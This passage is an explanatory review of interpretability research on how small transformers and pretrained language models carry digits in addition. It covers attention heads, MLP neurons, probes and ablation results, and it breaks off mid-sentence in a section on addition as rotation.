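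The models that also subtract reuse many of the components that perform addition. The researchers copied the weights of an accurate addition model into a larger one and trained it on four subtractions for every addition. In one such model, 42 of the 48 copied components still helped with addition, and 40 also helped with subtractions that had a positive answer. Components that had computed digit sums now computed digit differences as well.

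Small transformers can also retain heuristics. One model that both adds and subtracts used the first digit of the first number to predict the sign of the answer, since a number that starts with 8 or 9 is probably the larger one. It kept this heuristic even though it is sometimes wrong and the model also compares the numbers properly.

### Separate parts for finding and adding the carry

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a clearer division of labour in two-layer models with two heads per layer. In the main experiments, every position could read every other, and the model produced all three answer digits at once instead of from left to right. Kruthoff used pairs of numbers that add up to less than 1,000 and trained six models on 30% of them, each from different starting weights. All six reached perfect accuracy.

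The first layer mostly processes each column separately. Its attention brings together the column's two digits, and its MLP distinguishes between totals of 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more.

The second layer handles carries by using attention to move information from one column to the next. If the tens carry, the position for the hundreds digit attends to the tens. If only the units carry, the position for the tens digit attends to the units. This pattern identifies which digits need an extra 1, and the final MLP adds it.

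Kruthoff tested this by removing the final MLP. The table shows how often each digit of the answer was still correct, averaged over the six models.

| Type of sum | Hundreds (%) | Tens (%) | Units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Only the tens carry | 14 | 99 | 96 |
| Only the units carry | 89 | 10 | 99 |
| Units and tens both total 10 or more | 14 | 1 | 99 |
| Units carry into a nine column in the tens | 12 | 0 | 99 |

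Accuracy fell sharply only for digits that should have received a carry, and nearly all of these wrong digits were exactly 1 too low. In one model, removing about 86 of the final MLP's 128 neurons left digits that needed no carry correct and made every digit that needed one 1 too low.

With one head in the second layer removed, the models still added a carry wherever it belonged, but often added one where it didn't. On sums without carries, the hundreds digit was right 52% of the time and the tens digit 31%, and the wrong digits were off by 1. Kruthoff calls this a decision head because the model needs it to determine when to leave out a carry. The effect varied a lot between runs.

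Three-digit sums below 1,000 can't test long carry chains, because a carry can pass through at most one column whose digits sum to nine. Kruthoff therefore also studied a model that added four-digit numbers, including sums where the carry passes through two such columns. The model reached perfect accuracy. Removing its final MLP made every digit that needed a carry wrong, and adding 1 to each of those digits by hand corrected them all.

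The same parts don't do the same jobs in every model. With three layers, the decision about where to carry seemed to be spread over several heads. A model trained on three-digit sums got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right, but adding 100 six-digit examples to the training data raised this to 93%. In the model trained with those examples, the final MLP no longer had a clear role in adding the carry.

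### Carries in multiplication

In long multiplication, the carry can be much larger than 1. For column c, counted from 0 at the right, let S(c) be the sum of the digit products that belong to the column and g(c) the carry it receives. Then:

result digit = (S(c) + g(c)) mod 10

g(c + 1) = (S(c) + g(c)) / 10, rounded down

For 123 × 456, the units give 3 × 6 = 18, so the digit is 8 and the carry is 1. The tens give 2 × 6 + 3 × 5 = 27, which becomes 28 with the carry, so the digit is 8 and the next carry is 2. Continuing in this way gives 56088.

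In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Three models trained with spaces between the digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of the products right. The only model they trained without spaces got 1%. The researchers suggest that each space gives the model a position for working out the next digit, whereas without spaces the same position must also represent the previous digit. They haven't tested this explanation.

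In the best model, the space before a digit represented the incoming carry as an angle on a ring. After the fourth layer, the points for one column were ordered around the ring by carry, from 0 to 30. After the last layer, they were grouped by answer digit instead, so the model had apparently turned the carry into a digit.

To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers took the state at the space before the thousands digit from one problem and copied it into another. The two problems usually had the same column sum S but different carries, 5 in the first and 10 in the second. Copying the state after the third layer changed the digit to the one that fits the first problem's carry in 46% of cases, and copying it after the fifth layer did so in 84%.

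This is good evidence that the model computes something about the carry before the final layer. But because the pairs shared the same column sum, the copied state could have contained the total S + g instead of the carry alone. For some middle columns, the carry information appeared first at the space before the neighbouring digit, and copying the state at the digit's own space had little effect until late in the network. Satariyan and colleagues have not identified the attention heads that move this information.

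### A branch or a separate procedure

The small models show that a carry can have its own pathway, such as Kruthoff's 86 neurons, and still be part of a single procedure that covers every sum. In column addition, for example, the step "add the incoming carry" is a branch that changes the digit in some columns but not in others, while all columns use the same digit sums. A separate procedure for sums with carries would have its own route from the operands to the answer.

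A small transformer might handle a carry by adding a step to the digit sum or by using a separate procedure. Comparing the model's activity on sums with and without carries can't distinguish these possibilities, because some components should behave differently in either case. The order of learning can't distinguish them either. Quirke and Barez found that their model improved later on digits that needed a carry than on those that didn't. An added step would explain this delay, but a separate procedure could also take longer to learn.

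Removing components is more informative, but it takes two tests. The first is to remove the carry pathway and look at the errors. In Kruthoff's models, the answers were then 1 too low in the digits that should have received a carry, so the rest of the calculation still worked. This doesn't rule out separate procedures for sums with and without carries, because a model that had both might make the same errors by falling back on the procedure for sums without carries.

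The second test is to remove the part of the model that handles the digit sums. If the model uses a separate procedure for sums with carries, their accuracy should be mostly unaffected. Kruthoff ran this test on a version of the model that writes from left to right, like a language model. Removing the head that supplies the current column's sum reduced accuracy on sums with carries to 34%. Sums with carries therefore depend on the digit sum as well as the carry, as expected if carrying is a branch of one procedure.

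The multiplication model supports the same conclusion, since a carry of 0 lies on the same ring as the other values. Researchers need to run both tests on the carry heads found in pretrained models to tell whether those heads belong to a branch or to a separate procedure.

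## How pretrained language models handle carries

Language models trained on ordinary text also have components that matter mainly for carries. The models are good at adding a carry from the next column but much worse at anticipating one that starts further away. For example, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4, when told to answer directly, will probably give 900,000 or another number starting with 9 for 633331 + 266667, although the correct answer is 899,998. In four of the six columns the digits sum to 9, so those columns would pass on a carry from the right, but no column starts one.

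### Matched problems with and without a carry

Wang and colleagues studied Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma-7B, three open models that read and write numbers one digit at a time. They built pairs of addition problems that look almost the same but differ in whether a carry reaches the leading digit. In 35556 + 24447, the units produce a carry that passes through three columns whose digits sum to 9, so the answer starts with 6. In 35556 + 24442, the units sum to only 8, so there is no carry and the answer starts with 5.

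In both problems, the column that decides the first digit is four places to the right of the leading column, a distance of 4. At distance 1, as in 44 + 28, the two columns are adjacent, with no columns that sum to nine between them.

The first digit a model writes shows whether it has anticipated the carry. Tests at distances from 1 to 15 measured the probability that Mistral-7B gave to the correct first digit. The model clearly distinguished problems with a carry from those without one only at distance 1. Beyond distance 3, its probabilities were almost the same for both.

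The table shows accuracy in percent, first for problems with a carry and then for matching problems without one.

| Model | Distance 1 | Distance 4 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 / 98.3 | 30.0 / 80.2 | 17.9 / 23.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.2 / 98.1 | 48.2 / 44.2 | 0.7 / 0.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3 / 99.2 | 80.6 / 37.3 | 25.2 / 26.9 |

At distance 4, Gemma gets 80.6% of the problems with a carry right, but only 37.3% of those without. A model that added a carry on a fraction *q* of the problems, regardless of whether one was needed, would get at most *q* of the problems with a carry right and at most 1 − *q* of those without, so its two accuracies would add up to at most 100%. At distance 4 they add up to 110% for Mistral, 92% for Llama 2 and 118% for Gemma. Gemma therefore seems mostly to add a carry in these problems whether or not one is needed, and Mistral to leave it out.

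### The heads that bring in a carry

To find the components responsible, Wang and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of problems whose digits agree in every column to the left of the deciding one. For each token it reads, an attention head prepares a value vector, which is the information it can pass on from that position. The researchers took a head's value vector for a digit in the deciding column of one problem and put it into the run on the other, which had no carry. They then measured

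effect = P(first digit with a carry, after patching) − P(first digit with a carry, before patching)

In Mistral-7B, the largest average effect of any head was 0.52 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. The corresponding values in Llama 2 were 0.32 and 0.04. Adding digits before or after the relevant columns did not change which heads were most influential or how large their effects were.

At distance 1, Mistral's two most influential heads are in layers 17 and 20. Before the model writes each digit, these heads attend to the two digits in the next column to the right. At distance 2, the two most influential heads are in layers 3 and 15.

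Wang and colleagues conclude that a few heads in the middle layers control carries and that each handles a different distance. The evidence is good for distance 1 but weak for longer distances, where a head shifts a probability by only two percentage points, too little to show that it handles the carry. The longer-distance heads also spread their attention unevenly over the digits instead of focusing on the column where the carry starts. However, the researchers patched one head at a time, so they could have missed information spread across many heads.

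The heads seem to move digits rather than an already computed carry. Patching gave similar results when neither problem had a carry, as long as the transplanted digit and its new partner added up to 10 or more. Since there was no carry to copy, the model probably combined the two digits after the heads had moved them.

Ablation confirmed that the heads matter at distance 1. Removing the top two heads' attention to the deciding column lowered accuracy to 1.5% in Gemma, from 91.2% to 17.5% in Llama 2, and from 99.2% to 34.8% in Mistral. In all three models, about 98–99% of the changed answers matched the result of adding the digits without the carry.

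At distance 4, the same treatment lowered Gemma's accuracy from 80.6% to 49.7%, but the other two models' accuracy fell by only five or six points. At distance 10, Gemma's accuracy fell by less than five points and the others' by less than one. The treatment had little left to remove, since the models could hardly detect upcoming carries at these distances.

Removing the carry pathway also left the rest of the sum intact in Kruthoff's small transformers. Pretrained models therefore pass the first of the two tests for whether carrying is an added step in a single procedure. Wang and colleagues did not run the second test, which would remove the components that add the digits and check whether sums with carries also fail.

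### Giving the model the carry from outside

The heads may fail at longer distances because they attend to the wrong digits. Increasing their attention to the right digits helped somewhat. At distance 4, it raised Gemma's accuracy on problems with a carry from 80.6% to 92.7% and Mistral's from 30.0% to 41.8%. At distance 10, Mistral's accuracy rose only from 17.9% to 19.2%, so misplaced attention can't fully explain the failures.

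Wang and colleagues then combined both kinds of intervention on random sums of up to 60 digits. Before the model wrote each digit, an ordinary program worked out whether a carry was due. If not, the program blocked the heads from reading the next column, and if so, it increased their attention to the column where the carry started.

| Length of the numbers | Mistral-7B alone (%) | With the intervention (%) |
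|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 48.2 | 72.5 |
| 20 digits | 3.0 | 38.2 |
| 30 digits | 0.05 | 14.1 |
| 60 digits | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The improvement shows roughly how much accuracy Mistral loses because of missing carries. It doesn't show that Mistral can resolve long chains, because the program does the carrying. On about 35% of the 20-digit sums, Mistral could produce every digit correctly with the right carries but not without them. Most of its other errors on long numbers came from misalignment, where it added digits from different columns. The intervention helped Gemma much less, raising its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 0.1% to 4.3%.

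### Training on carry chains

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models don't carry systematically because their training data never required it. Wang and colleagues found some evidence related to this when they fine-tuned (further trained) Gemma 2 2B on addition. Of the training sums, 30% had a chain with a carry, 30% had a matching chain without one, and the rest were random. After training on distances up to 10, the model correctly solved 99.7% of problems with a carry at distance 4 and 91.7% at distance 10.

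The fine-tuned model had two new kinds of head. A "detection head" acts while the model reads the second number and brings together the two digits of a column. A "target head" acts at the equals sign and attends directly to the digit that starts the carry, such as the 7 in 233331 + 366671 = 600002. The researchers guess that the detection head helps establish which columns carry, and that this directs the target head to the right digit. Removing the detection head disrupted the target head's attention, as they expected.

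| Heads removed | Distance 1 (%) | Distance 2 (%) | Distance 4 (%) | Distance 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 91.7 |
| Detection head | 100 | 100 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Target head | 100 | 100 | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| Both | 100 | 99.5 | 44.1 | 48.1 |
| Random heads | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 90.5 |

Removing the new heads made no difference at short distances, which the original heads still handled. At longer distances, removing them reduced accuracy to about chance. A fine-tuned Llama 2 developed the same pair of heads, and removing them had the same effect.

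A pretrained model can learn to find a distant carry when its training data makes this necessary. But Gemma's accuracy dropped sharply beyond the longest distance in training, and at distance 12 no attention head had much effect on the carry.

### Looking one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose a simple rule that would produce this pattern of success and failure. To write a digit, the model uses only that digit's column and the next one to the right. If the next column doesn't settle whether there is a carry, the model guesses.

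For two numbers, one column is usually enough, since only the ten digit pairs that sum to 9, out of 100, leave the carry open. If the model guesses at random in those cases, its expected accuracy on the first digit is

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95

Baeumel and colleagues predict that models will get the first digit of three-digit sums right 97.4% of the time. This figure treats the 19 possible column totals, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. But ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and only one adds up to 0, and accounting for this lowers the prediction to 95%. Baeumel and colleagues describe their prediction as an almost exact match for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, whose accuracy was between 94.6% and 98.0%. Three of the four measurements are above 95%.

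More direct evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The table shows how often the hundreds digit was right.

| Tens column | Example | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry anywhere | 231 + 124 | 100 | 100 |
| Below 9, units carry | 236 + 125 | 100 | 99 |
| 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 |
| Exactly 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77 | 81 |
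| Exactly 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 86 |

The models made nearly all their errors where the rule predicts them, but they were right too often for the rule to be strictly true. If a model used no information from the units column, its scores on the last two rows could not add up to more than 100%, however it guessed. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models used some information from a column two places away.

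These results are compatible with the researchers' finding that probes could barely decode the units digit before the model wrote the hundreds digit. The carry depends only on whether the units column totals 10 or more, and a probe for that might have succeeded. The results are also compatible with the small patching effect that Wang and colleagues found at distance 2, if the information reaches the answer through many heads.

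Llama 3 8B, which writes a three-digit answer as a single token, got the hundreds digit right in all 200 sums with a nine column (one whose digits add up to nine). Baeumel and colleagues also tested it on six-digit sums, which it answers in two tokens of three digits each. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, a carry starts in the tens and passes through a nine column in the hundreds, so the last digit of the first token (the 3 in 223) depends on it. Llama 3's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in sums like this, but not when the carry started in the hundreds.

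Llama 3 can therefore follow a short carry chain inside the token it is writing, but it has difficulty with chains that start in a later token. The six-digit tests didn't include columns that sum to nine and receive no carry, so they can't show whether the model guesses or tends to leave the carry out.

#### Sums of more than two numbers

One column ahead is less useful when there are more numbers to add, because the incoming carry can take more values. With *k* numbers, it can be anything from 0 to *k* − 1. Let *t* be the total of the digits in the next column. The carry out of that column is certain only if adding *k* − 1 to *t* doesn't take it past the next multiple of 10, which means that the last digit of *t* must be 10 − *k* or less. With random digits, all ten last digits are equally likely, so for up to ten numbers

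share of columns that settle the carry = (11 − *k*) / 10

When four numbers are added, a column's own digits determine its carry in only 70% of columns. If the digits' total ends in 7, 8 or 9, the carry also depends on the carry from the column to the right. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits total 28, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3, depending on the carry from the units. The units total 21 and carry 2, which brings the tens to 30, so the carry into the hundreds is 3 and the answer is 901.

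The predictions in the table come from a random guess between the two possible carries. The measured values are for sums of three-digit numbers, with one solved example in the prompt.

| Numbers added | Predicted, first digit (%) | Mistral, first digit (%) | Gemma, first digit (%) | Mistral, units digit (%) | Gemma, units digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.2 |
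| 3 | 90 | 93.8 | 96.5 | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| 4 | 85 | 81.4 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 70.8 | 83.9 | 50.6 | 54.4 |

Accuracy on the first digit falls as the rule predicts, though Gemma stays above the prediction throughout. Gemma's higher accuracy alone doesn't contradict the rule, because a model can do better than a random guess without looking further ahead. Four random digits total at least 10 about 93% of the time, so if the next column totals 19, it almost certainly receives a carry and passes on 2 rather than 1.

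Errors in the units digit are a bigger problem for the lookahead explanation, because nothing carries into the units column and a limited lookahead can't cause errors there. As more numbers are added, accuracy on the units digit falls faster than on the first digit, to about half with five numbers. Mistral got only 15.5% of the five-number sums entirely right, and much of that failure must come from adding the digits themselves. The lookahead rule explains well where the first digit goes wrong in sums of two numbers, but it explains only part of why models do badly with several.

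### Separate representations and neurons for each digit

When models add several numbers, they tend to get single digits wrong. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that about 80% of Llama 3 8B's errors on sums of four to eight numbers were in one digit of the answer, often not the units digit. If the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. If the model estimated the total as a single quantity, its errors would more often be neighbouring numbers.

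Levy and Geva suspected that models represent each digit separately. They trained probes to map a digit *t* to a point on a circle:

(cos(2π*t*/10), sin(2π*t*/10))

On this circle, the ten digits are evenly spaced and 9 is next to 0. For numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy, and probes trained to read the whole number at once were correct less than 1% of the time.

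To find out whether Llama 3 uses these circles, they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle while the model completed prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit should change the answer from 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10–15% of the time, depending on the digit, compared with about 0.1% expected from random replacement. It gave a close answer about half the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but Llama 3 may also represent numbers in other ways.

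Representing digits as ten positions on a circle makes them easy to add but loses the carry. Moving seven steps around the circle and then five more ends at 2, the correct units digit of 7 + 5, but 0 + 2 ends at the same position. To get 12 rather than 2, the model also needs information about whether the sum reached 10.

#### Patching one digit of a sum

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that work on particular digits of the answer. For each neuron and digit position, they computed a Fisher score, which is high if the neuron responds similarly to problems with the same pair of digits at that position and differently to problems with other pairs. For example, a neuron with a high score for the units would respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, which both have 7 + 1 in the units.

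The groups they selected were largely distinct, and together they included an average of 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B. In that model, patching changed the answer to exactly the intended number in 51% of cases for the units group, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were between 15% and 34% in Llama 3 70B and between 44% and 54% in OLMo 2 7B. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several cut-offs for the Fisher score and reported the best one for each group.

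None of these problems involved a carry. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers transferred a units group from a problem that did. The base problem was 347 + 231 = 578, and the source was 347 + 415 = 762, where the units sum to 12. The patched answer should be 582 if the units group contained both the digit and the carry, and 572 if it contained only the digit.

Across 200 such pairs, the probability of answers like 572 rose far more than that of answers like 582. When the researchers patched the tens group from 347 + 482 = 829 into the base problem, the probability of 528, which keeps the original hundreds digit, likewise rose much more than that of 628. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model probably determines carries by a separate mechanism.

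This fits the small transformers, which compute digit sums and carries with different components. But the result is partly due to how the researchers selected the neurons. They chose the groups using only problems without carries, so a neuron that is active only when the units total 10 or more would have been inactive on all of them and could not have scored highly. The test shows that the neurons for the digit can function without conveying a carry, but it doesn't locate the neurons that do convey it.

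The answer 572 also does not show that the separate mechanism is a carry step. Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the last digit of 36 + 59 by one route and the approximate sum by another. If Llama 3 did something similar, replacing the last-digit route would also change only the last digit, turning 578 into 572.

Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, gives some independent support for the lookahead rule. Just before it wrote the hundreds digit, it had a large group of neurons for the hundreds and a group for the tens that shrank greatly after a few layers, but no group for the units. The model seems to work briefly on the next column, perhaps to check for a carry, and to leave the units for later.

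Baeumel and colleagues also link their groups to the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. One neuron that responds to even results belongs to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group. Such neurons could be part of a digit-by-digit procedure rather than an alternative to it. The researchers present this as preliminary because they inspected only the highest-scoring neurons, and did so by eye.

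### Where carries become readable

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct to detect whether the units, tens or hundreds carry in a three-digit addition. Each carry had its own dataset of 1,000 problems, half with that carry. At the last position of the prompt, the probes' accuracy began to rise steadily around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19.

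Probes could read the sum at almost the same depth as the carries. When they had to pick the exact sum from ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, their accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and levelled off near 100% by layer 19. A model that worked out the carries before using them to compute the sum might show a clearer gap between the two depths. According to the logit lens, the correct answer became the model's top prediction only between layers 23 and 31.

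Yan interprets the sequence as evidence of computation rather than memorization, but acknowledges that the model may not use a carry that a probe can read. If the model represents the sizes of the two units digits in a suitable form, a linear probe can add them and compare the sum with a threshold, thereby detecting a carry that the model never computed. To show that the model uses what the probe reads, one would have to change that information inside the model and see whether the tens digit of the answer changes by 1.

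*The Shape of Addition* (2026) used similar probes on Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B is a newer model that writes one digit at a time. Its early and middle layers contained almost no information about the next output digit. The probes for carries estimated a continuous quantity, which the researchers rounded down to get the carry (0, 1 or 2).

### Long sums in frontier models

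In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested much larger commercial models on adding two numbers with 1 to 100 digits. They gave each model 100 random problems of each length and asked for only the answer. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so their accuracies may not apply to current models.

Every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The version with code also failed sometimes, because it either didn't use the code or copied the result incorrectly.

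The researchers looked for two kinds of error. In a misalignment error, the answer begins like the sum produced by shifting one of the numbers sideways. In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit is off by 1, and either the column to its right totalled 9 and the model carried anyway, or that column totalled 10 and the model didn't carry.

Close-carry errors and misaligned numbers together accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers.

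Misalignment seems to depend on tokenization. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which tokenize digits in groups of three, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma 3 27B, which apparently tokenize each digit separately, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Errors in long sums can therefore have causes unrelated to carries.

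#### Close carries and nine columns

Bie and colleagues count a column as a close carry when its total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. Every nine column is therefore a close carry, since its digits total 9 without an incoming carry and 10 with one. Close carries also include columns whose digits sum to 8 and receive a carry, and columns whose digits sum to 10 and receive none. In long random numbers, about 19% of columns are close carries, and a little over half of those are nine columns.

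The difference could help distinguish two explanations of the errors. A model that looked exactly one column ahead would make errors only at columns whose digits sum to 9, because a sum of 8 or 10 determines the carry by itself. A model that imprecisely estimated the combined size of the remaining digits should make errors at all four kinds of borderline column. Bie and colleagues don't report the four kinds separately, so their results fit either explanation.

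They did test whether errors at different close carries are independent. If a model gets each one wrong with the same probability *p*, it should get a problem with *n* close carries right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

provided that it makes no other errors. With *p* = 2% and 15 close carries, for example, it would get 74% of problems right. The researchers selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many the model got right before its first error. The results were often close to what this formula implies, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than at earlier ones.

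A small, constant chance of error at each borderline column is thus enough to make accuracy fall steadily with length. This chance is estimated from answers alone, which don't show what goes wrong inside the model. Some of these systems can also reason at length before they answer, so their errors may not reflect single-pass addition.

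## Whether frequency, carries or length switch a model between mechanisms

A switch is a property of the input that determines which of two mechanisms produces the answer. If operand frequency were a switch, a model might recall the answer to 24 + 18 but compute the answer to 23 + 18.

A model can be less accurate on one kind of problem than another without switching mechanisms. A single mechanism may work less well on some inputs, as column addition would if the model misread rare numbers. A model may also run two mechanisms on every problem and combine their results, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59, where one mechanism produced the sum's approximate size and the other its last digit.

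### How to test for a switch

If a model uses mechanism A for one class of problems and mechanism B for another, damaging A should reduce accuracy on the first class but not the second, and damaging B should do the reverse.

| Arrangement | Damage to A | Damage to B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Only the first class fails | Only the second class fails |
| Every problem needs both | Both classes fail | Both classes fail |
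| Every problem needs A, and the second class also needs B | Both classes fail | Only the second class fails |
| A does everything but is less reliable on the second class | Both classes get worse, the second more | There is no B |

Finding that damage to a component spoils only one class of problems is not enough to show that a model uses separate mechanisms. Removing the final MLP from Kruthoff's small transformers, for example, spoiled only the digits that needed a carry, although the carry was a step in a shared procedure. A difference in difficulty can produce the same result. If a model only just gets one class of problems right, slight damage to a component that serves both classes will spoil that class first.

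Overall accuracy can rule out a switch even if nobody knows which property would control it. Take a model that starts with every answer right, and let s(A) be the share of problems it still solves without A, and s(B) the share it still solves without B. Then

share of problems that need both ≥ 1 − s(A) − s(B)

With a perfect switch, every problem needs exactly one mechanism, so s(A) and s(B) add up to 1. If the model solved 20% of problems after each kind of damage, at least 60% of problems would need both mechanisms.

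The test can miss a switch if each mechanism can solve problems the other normally handles, so a researcher should also keep only mechanism A, or only mechanism B, and see which problems the model still solves.

### Different circuits for different lengths

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) make the most direct claim that a model changes its method. They divided additions into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and gave them to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each group, they patched one attention head at a time and measured the effect on the answer, which gave them a profile of how much each head mattered.

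They call a model algorithmically stable if these profiles never differ by more than a chosen amount ε:

difference(profile of group t, profile of group t′) ≤ ε, for every pair of groups

Gemma's profiles fell into three rough classes. When the operands had equal length, most of the influential heads were in layers 14 to 17. When one operand had a single digit, the influential heads were in early and late layers, and they differed depending on which operand was longer. For the remaining groups, the influential heads were spread through the network. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model changes algorithm as the lengths change, but they did not identify any of the algorithms.

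The profile for adding two one-digit numbers looked unlike all the others. The researchers conjecture that the model retrieves these sums from memory and that its circuits for longer sums use the same retrieval. If so, retrieval would be a step within the longer calculation, like recalling a one-digit sum during column addition, rather than an alternative to computing.

This evidence has a serious gap because the researchers compared only attention heads. They assumed that heads carry out algorithms and that MLPs mainly store facts. But Stolfo and colleagues found that late MLPs write the result of an arithmetic problem, so the comparison left out the components most likely to do the addition, as well as any MLP that retrieves one-digit sums.

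The heads could also differ between lengths even if the algorithm stays the same. Gemma 2 tokenizes each digit separately, so the two units digits are much closer together in 4821 + 7 than in 4821 + 5637. A model that always added column by column might need different heads to combine the units digits at these different distances.

#### Comparing whole circuits

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, repeated the comparison with MLPs included. Gemma 2 2B has more than 79,000 connections between components when one counts them in this way. For each group of additions, Sun estimated the importance of every connection e as

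c(e) = average over problems of (score without e − score with e)

where the score measures the model's performance. Sun then ranked the connections by importance and computed the correlation between the rankings for each pair of groups. A correlation of 1 means that the connections come in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. In Sun's definition, a model is stable if the average correlation stays above a chosen level for every way of dividing up the problems that the researcher considers.

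With a threshold of 0.6 for treating two groups as equivalent, the 64 groups formed about five clusters:

- operands of equal length
- operands that differ by one digit
- a longer first operand
- a longer second operand
- a single-digit second operand

At a threshold of 0.4, all the groups formed one cluster, so every length relies partly on the same connections. About 80% of the clusters appeared as the threshold rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Sun treats this sudden increase as a sign of distinct families of circuits. The increase would also occur if most of the correlations lay in that range, even with no natural boundary between methods.

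Gemma's accuracy also changed with the order of the operands, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun argues that a model that had learned that a + b = b + a would use the same circuit for both orders. The result shows that Gemma treats the two operands differently, but a single procedure for lining up columns could also produce this difference if it worked better when the longer number came first. Sun acknowledges that different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, but defends the measure by arguing that duplicate mechanisms are wasteful and should make a model generalize less well.

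Length also correlates with carries and operand frequency. With random digits, 45% of one-digit sums have a carry, compared with more than 99% of eight-digit sums. A given one-digit number also appears in text far more often than a given eight-digit number. So even if Gemma did use different methods for short and long sums, the cause might be carries or frequency rather than length. Sun mentions the option of dividing additions by whether they need a carry, but the experiment divides them only by length.

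Neither study removed the circuit for one cluster and tested the model on another, so the results show that the importance of components changes with length, but not that the model has separate mechanisms.

### Two processes that every sum needs

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found two processes in one model and ran ablations that help show whether the processes are alternatives. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sums of numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model added 99.74% of new pairs correctly.

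For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", most MLPs raised the scores of numbers near 108, the correct answer. Some layers also favoured numbers at regular intervals. The MLP in layer 33, for instance, raised the scores of all even numbers.

Fourier analysis describes such patterns as a sum of waves, each repeating after a fixed period. Waves with long periods change slowly along the number line, so they can be high across a broad region around 108 but can't separate 108 from 107. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 peak at every number that has the same remainder as 108 after division by 2, 5 or 10. The sum of the waves is highest at 108.

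Zhou and colleagues then filtered out the slow or the fast waves from the model's components. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Waves removed | From attention only (%) | From MLPs only (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Fast | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The model seems to use both slow and fast waves on the same sum. If it used only one kind for each sum, the two figures in the last column should add up to about 100%. They add up to 33%, so at least two thirds of the sums must need both. The errors fit this reading too. Without the slow waves in the MLPs, the answers kept the right units digit but were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without the fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

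The researchers ran the ablations on a fine-tuned model, but they found similar waves in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, which they prompted with examples instead of fine-tuning. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors. This isn't strong evidence for waves, because the pattern could arise if the fast waves were more reliable than the slow ones, but a missed carry into the tens or hundreds also gives an error of 10 or 100.

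Another experiment supports the idea that number representations can affect accuracy without the model switching mechanisms. GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on the same kind of sums, reached only 54% accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the number representations of a pretrained model and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. The other weights started from random values, so the improvement came from the representations. If frequent numbers have better representations than rare ones, a model could be more accurate on frequent numbers for the same reason.

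### Addition as rotation

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes a procedure that would use such representations. The paper tests three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In their account, a model represents a number a as a position on a line and on four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The whole representation resembles a helix. On the circle with period T, the number sits at the angle 2πa/T, so addition becomes rotation:

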